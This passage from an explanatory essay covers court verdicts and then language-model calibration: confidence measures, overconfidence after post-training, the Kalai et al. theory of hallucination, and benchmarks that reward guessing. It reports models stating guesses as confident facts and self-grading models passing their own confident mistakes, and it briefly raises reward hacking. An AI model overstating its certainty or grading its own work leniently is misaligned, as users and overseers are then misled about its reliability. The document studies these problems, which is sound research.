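A guilty verdict is a flat assertion that publicly blames the defendant and allows the state to punish them. Ross suggests that it should also represent what members of the community would have believed if they had heard the evidence, since few can attend the trial. He therefore thinks a court should convict only people it fully believes are guilty.

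"Not guilty" is more like abstention, because it means only that the prosecution hasn't proved its case. If conviction requires a 91% probability of guilt, it covers both a defendant who is almost certainly innocent and one who is 90% likely to be guilty. Employers and neighbors can't tell which from the verdict, so an innocent person may remain under suspicion after an acquittal.

A third verdict can reduce this ambiguity. Scotland long had one, "not proven", which acquitted the defendant as fully as "not guilty" did. Judges never told juries when to use it, but Ross thinks juries could use it to show that the evidence didn't strongly support either guilt or innocence. Some studies suggest that it also made jurors less likely to convict, perhaps because it offered a compromise. Campaigners objected that it was especially common in rape cases, where it made up 44% of acquittals, compared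 with 20% for other crimes. By 2024 the Scottish government was trying to abolish it.

Other proposals would give guilty verdicts degrees as well. Talia Fisher describes a system with separate verdicts for guilt beyond any doubt, guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and guilt on clear and convincing evidence, each with its own consequences. Federico Picinali discusses a conditional acquittal, which would leave the defendant unpunished but lead to a harsher sentence if a court later convicted them of another crime.

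In the most extreme version, punishment would rise steadily with the probability of guilt. Suppose 100 defendants are each 60% likely to have committed a crime that carries ten years in prison. A court applying the usual standard would acquit them all, including about 60 who are guilty. Under graded punishment, each would serve six years, for a total of 600. That is about the total the guilty defendants deserve, but the roughly 40 innocent defendants would serve about 240 of those years. This differs from dividing damages between bus companies, which can leave each company paying about what it owes, because innocent defendants deserve no prison time.

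A court could also announce only that a defendant is 85% likely to be guilty and let others decide how to act on that. This would sometimes be more useful than a verdict. For example, a school and a warehouse deciding whether to employ the defendant would face different consequences if they were wrong, as Ben and Carla did, so each could apply its own threshold. But whether to imprison the defendant has to be a single decision for everyone, so someone would have to decide what probability was high enough for prison. If the law fixed that threshold in advance, announcing a probability would amount to giving a verdict.

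## Do language models have probabilities worth reporting?

Researchers can test a language model's probabilities by asking it thousands of questions with known answers and comparing its confidence with how often it is right. These tests show that models' probabilities are usually informative, since answers with higher probabilities tend to be right more often. But the percentages that models give in their replies are mostly too high, by an amount that varies a lot between models and tasks.

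### Five ways to read a probability

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose someone asks a model when the Seven Years' War started, and it outputs "1756". Researchers have at least five ways to get a probability that this answer is right.

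We can look up the probability that a language model gave to "1756" as the next token. This measures how likely the model was to write those characters at that point.

Researchers can show a model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and look up the probability the model assigns to the reply "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) calls this probability P(True). It measures the model's confidence in that particular answer.

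A user can ask a model the same question ten times and count the replies. If eight replies are "1756", the agreement is 80%. This measures consistency, so a mistake the model makes every time scores 100%.

Researchers can record a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They can then use the activations for thousands of questions, along with the correct answers, to fit a simple formula called a linear probe, which turns activations into a probability that the model's answer is right. A good probe shows that the activations contain information about whether the answer is right, but not that the model uses it.

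Another way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it for a percentage. This stated confidence is the easiest measure for an ordinary user to get, but it is only more generated text and depends on how training taught the model to answer such requests.

### Why a likely wording isn't a likely claim

The token "time" is almost certain to follow "Once upon a", but the phrase makes no claim that could be true or false. Even when text does make a claim, the claim's probability is spread over many wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that could name the capital of France by writing "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15%, and "Lyon" has the other 5%. The most likely wording has a probability of only 50%, but the replies that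 mean Paris have a total probability of 95%. Long replies make the problem worse. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole sentence has a probability of about 12%, even if its claim is sound.

One solution is to give the model a list of lettered options, so that each answer is a single token. Another is to sample many replies, group them by meaning and count the replies in each group, which is how Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence.

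### The starting point in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

P(True) was poorly calibrated when the model saw no examples of the task, but reasonably well calibrated when it saw 20. Showing the model several of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially on questions with short answers.

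The team also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they could answer a question correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They asked each trivia question 30 times and used the share of right answers as the target. They measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions, which shows that it could learn to predict its own successes. This ability only partly carried over to guessing a passage's last word, where the model scored 0.61 before training on that task and others, and 0.85 after.

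### How well do the signals separate right from wrong?

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with agreement among ten answers in several recent models. The table gives the AUROC, followed by the calibration error in percentage points. To calculate this error, researchers group answers by confidence and average the groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

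| Test and signal | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General exam (MMLU-Pro), stated | 0.81, 7.6 | 0.81, 8.7 | 0.85, 2.5 |
| General exam, agreement | 0.73, 8.6 | 0.79, 9.2 | 0.75, 9.0 |
| Specialist exam (SuperGPQA), stated | 0.66, 22.2 | 0.67, 25.6 | 0.70, 5.9 |
| Specialist exam, agreement | 0.66, 22.3 | 0.70, 23.1 | 0.69, 24.1 |
| Olympiad problems, stated | 0.88, 13.8 | 0.83, 19.6 | 0.90, 3.6 |
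| Olympiad problems, agreement | 0.91, 5.3 | 0.92, 3.6 | 0.87, 13.2 |
| Tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld), stated | 0.83, 7.7 | 0.58, 39.7 | 0.70, 16.4 |

All of these signals do better than chance, but neither method is best on every task. Agreement works well for Gemini and Qwen on olympiad problems, perhaps because wrong solutions differ from one another. On the general exam, asking for a percentage distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than agreement does, at about a tenth of the cost. The app tasks are harder to judge because a failed attempt can look like a successful one.

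Probes often do better than stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen3-14B's activations on 10,000 trivia questions, then tested it on other factual questions. On one set, where the model was right 27% of the time, its stated confidence had a calibration error of 53 points, compared with 1.4 for the probe. The probe's AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.81 for stated confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes beat stated confidence in three domains, and that the probes were usually better calibrated after the model had worked out a solution than before.

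A probe can predict whether answers are right just by recognizing hard questions. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.65, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as a majority vote. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in a model's reasoning, activations added little to a measure of question difficulty when comparing different questions, though they still helped to distinguish between two answers to the same question. Relying on difficulty is a serious limitation when choosing between answers, but less so when deciding whether to trust a single answer. People are also wrong more often about hard questions, and good forecasters allow for that.

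Even if a model has information about whether its answer is right, its stated confidence may not reflect it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the activation pattern that predicts accuracy is almost unrelated to the one that predicts stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the overconfidence to a small group of components that hardly respond to whether the answer is right, and adjusting ten of them greatly improved calibration. Stated confidence may partly measure how likely a model is to commit to an answer. In experiments described in *Not One Belief* (2026), it predicted this better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

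### How far is stated confidence too high?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions, and nearly all of them were underconfident on easy science and reading questions, which is the same pattern people show.

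In one of the sets, models were given a person's sex and an age they had already reached, and had to guess the age at which the person would die and say how likely the guess was to be close. Life tables give the true probability. When "close" meant within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34%, but the true probability was under 10%. Over the whole set, models trained to reason before answering were well calibrated on average, with a mean confidence of 53.5% against a true probability of 54.2%. The other models had a mean confidence of 66.5% against a true probability of 52.8%.

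Some newer models are underconfident instead. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place at a particular time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and saying "25%" each time. A score worse than that doesn't prove poor calibration, because a model that was right 70% of the time and always said "70%" would be perfectly calibrated and still score 0.21. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 was clearly bad.

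Other frontier models are still far too confident. In a question-answering test reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%. Its average confidence in these answers was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. A listener who believed the 98.5% would assert these answers even at an error penalty of 65, while the actual accuracy justifies asserting them only if the penalty is less than 5. Small models can be much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

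The largest gap between a strong model's stated probabilities and its actual results comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved 9. The probabilities were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

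Part of that gap may come from how the list was made. Anyone who picks the problems that look most solvable will pick many whose difficulty they have underestimated, so the model might have been less overconfident about problems chosen by someone else. The AUROC is also a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. Even so, a mathematician would do better to start with the problems the model rated highest, but shouldn't expect to solve most of them.

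A model's confidence can also fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing authorship. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.85 on a general exam therefore doesn't guarantee that the same model's confidence will be informative on an unusual task.

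### What later training does to calibration

Developers first train a base model to predict text. This training uses the logarithmic score, a strictly proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest probabilities for the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues explain how calibration about claims could emerge as a by-product. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, a base model puts 70% of its probability on replies with one meaning, but those replies are right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other meanings would improve its score, so training should make that correction if it is easy to learn.

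The correction is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often its replies will express each meaning. This is hard if it has to reason at length before answering. As the theory predicts, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered directly, but not when they wrote out their reasoning.

Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, please users or solve problems. Rewarding right answers doesn't have the same effect as a proper score. Suppose one answer is 60% likely to be right and another 40%. A model that gives them in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one that always gives the first is right 60% of the time. The reward favors giving the first answer every time. If the model learns to do this, ten repeated replies will all give the same answer, even though it is only 60% likely to be right.

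*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this later training. Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam rose in every case, but the calibration error of the answer probabilities also rose, from 4–10 points to 11–42. On average, the trained models stated a confidence 18 points higher when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. Someone who wants a more realistic figure can therefore paste the model's answer back in as if it were their own.

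The effect of later training on calibration depends on the kind of training. In the small open models that Moon studied, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9 points higher after training on preferences between answers than after the preceding supervised stage. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models too confident in their wrong answers. They argue mathematically that the changes that most improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration.

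*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison by training one 7-billion-parameter model in three ways on the same math problems. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to copy a stronger model's correct solutions. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct final answers. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned from the stronger model's probabilities for each token. The paper measures confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. The table gives averages over four tests.

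| Training | AUROC of confidence before solving | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before it started solving was higher on problems it would fail, but its confidence over a complete solution was the most useful of all. After distillation, the pattern was reversed. Early confidence was informative, but later in the solution the model became more confident in wrong attempts than in right ones. Later training therefore affects when confidence is informative, not only how well calibrated it is. These results come from one small model and only cover mathematics. The measure of confidence before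 solving also uses only the first token of the reply, which may reflect how solutions usually begin more than how hard the problem is.

### What rescaling can repair

If later training raises a model's confidence consistently across questions, someone with a record of its answers can correct for it, just as they could learn to read one forecaster's "60%" as 80%. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that a single adjustment, called temperature scaling, largely fixed this on three different tests. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of each probability by a constant, then rescales the resulting probabilities so they add up to 1. With two options and their constant of 2.5, a probability of 97% becomes 80%.

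Rescaling can't restore discrimination that a model has lost, just as it can't help the forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain every morning tell wet days from dry ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar case. GPT-4.1 made 554 choices in a picture-based placement task with an average token probability of 97%, but only 53% of them were right. Temperature scaling with a constant of 16.5 lowered the average to 53%. But the AUROC was 0.64 before and 0.62 after, and the Brier score improved only from 0.44 to 0.27, which is still slightly worse than the 0.25 that giving 53% every time would have scored.

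A correction also has to suit the task. Lowering every percentage by the right amount for hard questions would make the models in Michael and colleagues' study even more underconfident on easy ones. Xi and colleagues found that their probe, fitted to trivia, still ranked answers usefully on math problems, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that rescaling only partly corrected preference-trained models, whose most confident answers were still right less often than predicted.

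Improving discrimination takes new information. Zhang and colleagues get it from the model's own history. Their method finds 50 similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and counts how many it got right. It then shows the model examples from this record, asks for a new percentage and averages the two figures. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the app tasks, this raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.88 and reduced the calibration error from 16 points to 9. Someone other than the model has to mark the past work, however. When the models graded themselves, the method did worse than with no grades at all, because they passed exactly the confident mistakes that the record was meant to catch. (Developers can also train a model to state better percentages in the first place.)

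### Are these probabilities credences?

A language model's probability can be useful without being a degree of belief, just as a barometer reading can. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether language models have degrees of belief, or credences, as people do. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false. A base model's internal states only need to help it predict text, much of which is untrue, so on their account these states aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world. Training for truthfulness can give the states a new purpose and make them beliefs.

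To find the credence of such a model in a claim, they would ask it "Is it the case that the pharmacy is open?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it could say yes, and of all the ways it could say no. The credence is

yes / (yes + no).

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence by its chances of giving each answer. If a model asked whether the pharmacy is open has a 48% chance of saying yes, a 12% chance of saying no and a 40% chance of avoiding the question, its credence that the pharmacy is open is 0.48/0.60, or 80%. Coherence norms, the rules about how a rational person's beliefs should fit together, would then apply. The model should have a 20% credence that the pharmacy isn't open, and 35% would be irrational. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their definition covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that could lie.

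Coherence doesn't guarantee calibration, since a model could give 100% to a false claim and 0% to its denial. This account is also in some tension with the training results, because Hofweber and colleagues think human feedback is one way a model could acquire beliefs, and training on it tends to make models overconfident.

A rational credence should also change with the evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this with two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A helpful passage raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence on science questions from 85% to 94%, as it should. Misleading solutions to math problems raised it from 74% to 93%, while accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. That rise isn't clearly irrational, because the model was rating whatever answer it gave, and a misleading solution does support a wrong answer. Irrelevant passages should have made no difference, but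 they lowered GPT-3.5's confidence on the science questions from 85% to 71%, and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. If newer models react the same way, a user who pastes in unrelated background material could change the stated confidence without adding any evidence.

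## Why do language models state guesses as facts?

When asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, the language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong, even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. Researchers call such plausible, confident falsehoods hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a two-part explanation. Learning to predict text leads a model to make errors about facts that follow no pattern, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version by Kalai and colleagues that adds an experiment on four models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

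### Why predicting text leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues show that language models would make errors even if everything in their training text were true. False statements in that text are another source of hallucinations.

Their proof connects writing true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, of the kind the model learned from, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. It marks a statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The theorem is that a model's rate of writing errors is at least about twice its error rate on this test:

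err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, err_iiv is the share of test statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the cutoff and how often such statements occur in the kind of text it learned from.

A model can fail the test by accepting falsehoods or by rejecting truths, and both lead it to write errors. It accepts a falsehood only if its probability of writing that falsehood is above 1/|E|. The same falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, which explains the factor of two. If the model rejects a truth, it has given that truth too little probability. When δ is small, most of the missing probability goes to other statements below the cutoff, and nearly all of those are false because falsehoods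 greatly outnumber truths.

Suppose the training text never gives the birthday of a woman called Zoe. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and a model with no reason to prefer any of them gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up half the test. Its err_iiv is therefore 0.5. With δ at 0, the lower bound on its error rate is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A date picked at random is wrong 364 times in 365, also about 99.7%. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, so models rarely misspell words.

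Other errors occur because the model is badly suited to a pattern that does exist. Language models of the 1980s often predicted each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If "she" and "he" are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Modern models have similar difficulty counting letters because they process text as tokens. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

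### What facts that appear once can predict

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

It would be natural to conclude that models forget facts they have seen only once, but the proof doesn't depend on forgetting. The errors come from facts that never appeared at all, and the facts that appeared once show how many of those to expect. Kalai and colleagues take this idea from Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if 20 of every 100 mentions of a birthday are the only mention of it, about 20% of future questions about birthdays will concern one the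 model has never seen. (This assumes that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.)

The exact bound is a little lower. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, it holds with at least 99% probability that

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If sr is 20% and δ is 0, a billion examples give a bound of about 19%, but a million give only about 8%. The rule of thumb therefore needs a great deal of data. The bound can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that nearly reaches it, by memorizing every fact it sees and guessing at random about the rest.

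The rule correctly predicts that models seldom get country capitals wrong, since the training text repeats them often. It is less accurate for references to books and articles. Authors' web pages, résumés and other publications tend to repeat these too, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but counting the facts that appear only once can badly underestimate how often a model will be wrong.

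### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Because the bound subtracts δ, a model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues say that a well-trained assistant should be. They are referring to calibration as a generator, which means producing kinds of text about as often as they occur in what the model learned from. They aren't arguing against honest probabilities, which require a model to be calibrated as a reporter, so that about 80% of the claims to which it gives an 80% probability are true.

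Suppose people in the training text who are asked for an obscure person's birthday give the right date 70% of the time and say "I don't know" the other 30%. A model that has learned these proportions, but not the date, will answer "I don't know" 30% of the time and otherwise name a random date. As a generator it is perfectly calibrated, with a δ of 0, but 69.8% of its replies are false. A calibrated reporter with the same information would give any particular date a 0.3% chance of being right.

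A model that always output "I don't know" would never give a wrong date, but it would be a badly calibrated generator, with a δ of 0.7, because it would give that reply 100% of the time instead of 30%. Training to predict text discourages this because the logarithmic score penalizes the mismatch.

A reporter could use the information in the generator's probabilities. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, a good sign that they were guesses, but someone who asked only once would have seen a single date with no warning.

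Calibrated confidence reports don't guarantee true answers either. A model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it always reports 0% confidence, while a model that is always right and reports the same confidence has the worst possible calibration, even though it never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues therefore object to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination, especially since some users ignore low-confidence warnings.

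None of this makes hallucination inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Later training could teach it to abstain, even if that made it less well calibrated as a generator.

### Why guessing wins on most tests

Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations survive later training partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". With no penalty for errors (L = 0), the assertion threshold is also 0, so any answer with some chance of being right is worth giving. On 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that guesses random dates would on average earn 10 points and state 3,640 falsehoods, while a model that abstains would earn 0 points.

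"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks that were influential in 2025, covering exam questions, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some factual errors could earn 5 or 6. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but Google and OpenAI had used several of them to present their own models.

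Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how ranking models by accuracy can favor the less reliable one. The table gives OpenAI's figures for two of its small models, followed by a rerun in the *Nature* paper. In the last two rows, each question included an instruction to guess if unsure, since only right answers earned credit.

| Test | Model | No answer | Right | Wrong |
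|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| OpenAI's figures | o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| Rerun, scoring not stated | GPT-5-mini | 63.2% | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| Rerun, scoring not stated | o4-mini | 2.6% | 20.6% | 76.8% |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 1.5% | 21.8% | 76.7% |
| Rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 0.4% | 20.2% | 79.3% |

In OpenAI's figures, o4-mini is 2 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but makes nearly three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, a penalty above about 0.04 points per error would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-thinking-mini would lose 4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini would lose 51. Both models answered too many questions for that penalty and would have scored higher by abstaining on every one.

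The rerun suggests that GPT-5-mini was mostly right to abstain. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more of every 100 questions but got only about 6 more correct. It also overtook o4-mini on accuracy, so the original ranking had partly measured how often each model guessed.

### Putting the scoring in the question

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for errors, but a model that doesn't know the penalty can't tell how sure it needs to be before answering. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question. A question might offer 75% credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to giving one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, and deducting three for an error. They want to change the main benchmarks this way instead of adding more specialist tests of hallucination, because they think developers will neglect those tests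 while the main scores still reward guessing.

A February 2026 experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. With this safeguard, a model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". The table shows points per 100 questions, without the check and then with it.

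| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score at L = 1, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score at L = 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the score at L = 1. When the question didn't state the scoring, the check reduced GPT-5's errors from 44% to 14% and Gemini's from 28% to 9%. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. When the question did state the scoring, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

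The improvement at zero penalty is less impressive than it looks, because the model used a different procedure. Abstaining was pointless there, so when its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of withholding both. A developer interested only in accuracy could do that without an open rubric. The rubric lets one system select which procedure to use. The check also takes more computation than a single answer, and the experiment did not account for this.

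Stating the penalty helped even without the check, raising Grok 4's score at L = 1 from 2 to 22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero, which is worse than always abstaining. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. All but one model abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. The models may have been overconfident or may have applied the rule badly, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

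### Limits and objections

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so open rubrics differ from everyday use. Someone asking about a drug dose expects the assistant to realize that a mistake could be dangerous. A test that left the scoring unstated could measure whether the assistant realizes this, but the examiners would first have to decide how harmful each mistake was. The scheme also sorts replies only into right, wrong and abstaining, with no separate treatment of hedges such as "I would guess 1756".

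The evidence about what causes hallucinations is weaker than the evidence about what tests reward. The survey shows that benchmarks favor guessing, but the paper doesn't test whether a model trained under different scoring guesses less. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating their effects empirically. It proposes comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones, because a model's ability is about the same in both but the honest response differs.

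Human feedback may add to the pressure from benchmarks to sound sure. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on those ratings inherit the preference. Changing the benchmarks wouldn't remove that preference. But training on human feedback has also reduced some hallucinations, so its overall effect depends on what the raters reward.

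Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argues that AI companies have no economic incentive to fix the problem, according to Tangermann's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*. Users might well abandon an assistant that declined half their questions, as GPT-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA. But SimpleQA is full of obscure trivia, and businesses that rely on an assistant's answers have reason to pay for fewer errors.

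### How often models guess wrongly in 2026

Scores on at least one test that penalizes errors have risen quickly. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions and penalizes wrong answers as much as it rewards right ones, so a model with equal numbers of each scores 0. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). According to the firm, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33 by April 2026. In the autumn, it reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 44 until Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

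The most accurate model in April, GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly and scored 20, which implies that it got about 37% wrong. By autumn the most accurate was Fable 5.1, with 68% right, about 22% wrong, and roughly 10% neither. On those figures, accepting Fable 5.1's unhedged answers is worthwhile as long as a wrong answer is no more than about 3 times as bad as a right answer is good. For GPT-5.5 the limit is 1.5 times. A user should not rely on either model's unaided answers to questions this hard if a mistake would be nine times as bad as a right answer is good.

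Knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model better at declining questions it can't answer. In June 2026, *Behold Mythos!* reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for both accuracy and overall score, but 15th for avoiding hallucinations, a ranking based on how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. At one point in the autumn, the lowest hallucination rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. OpenAI had explained how this could happen. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough. A low hallucination rate therefore means little unless we also know how many questions the model gets right.

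Some developers now count errors as well as right answers. Anthropic's 2026 system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, compares how Claude Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 answered factual questions from memory. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its accuracy was therefore higher, but its net score, which also accounts for errors, was slightly lower.

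## Do language models answer only when their confidence clears a stated threshold?

Language models tend to decline the questions they are less sure of, but many adjust how often they answer only slightly, or not at all, when the stated threshold changes. The scores in Kalai and colleagues' experiment couldn't show whether models that answered too often were overconfident or were misapplying the threshold. Later experiments distinguish between these explanations.

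### What it takes to follow a threshold

To follow a stated threshold, a model must be allowed to abstain, have a usable estimate of the probability that its answer is right, and compare that estimate with the threshold.

Suppose t is 0.75, so a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. A model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 40 of them right. It earns 40 points for the right answers and 40 × 0.75 = 30 for abstaining on the rest, which averages 0.70 a question. It would have earned 0.75 by abstaining every time. The difference is

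share answered × (accuracy of those answers − t) = 0.6 × (0.667 − 0.75) = −0.05.

A more selective model could have beaten 0.75. One that answered only 30 questions and got 27 right would average 0.795.

The model could have scored 0.70 because it overrated its answers or because it ignored the threshold. Its abstention rate isn't enough to tell which, because a model that declines 90% of questions at every threshold looks careful even though it ignores the threshold.

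A better test is to ask the model the same questions at several thresholds. If it declines a question at t = 0.5, its confidence in its answer must be below 50%, so it should also decline that question at 0.9.

### Small models respond to the wording, not the number

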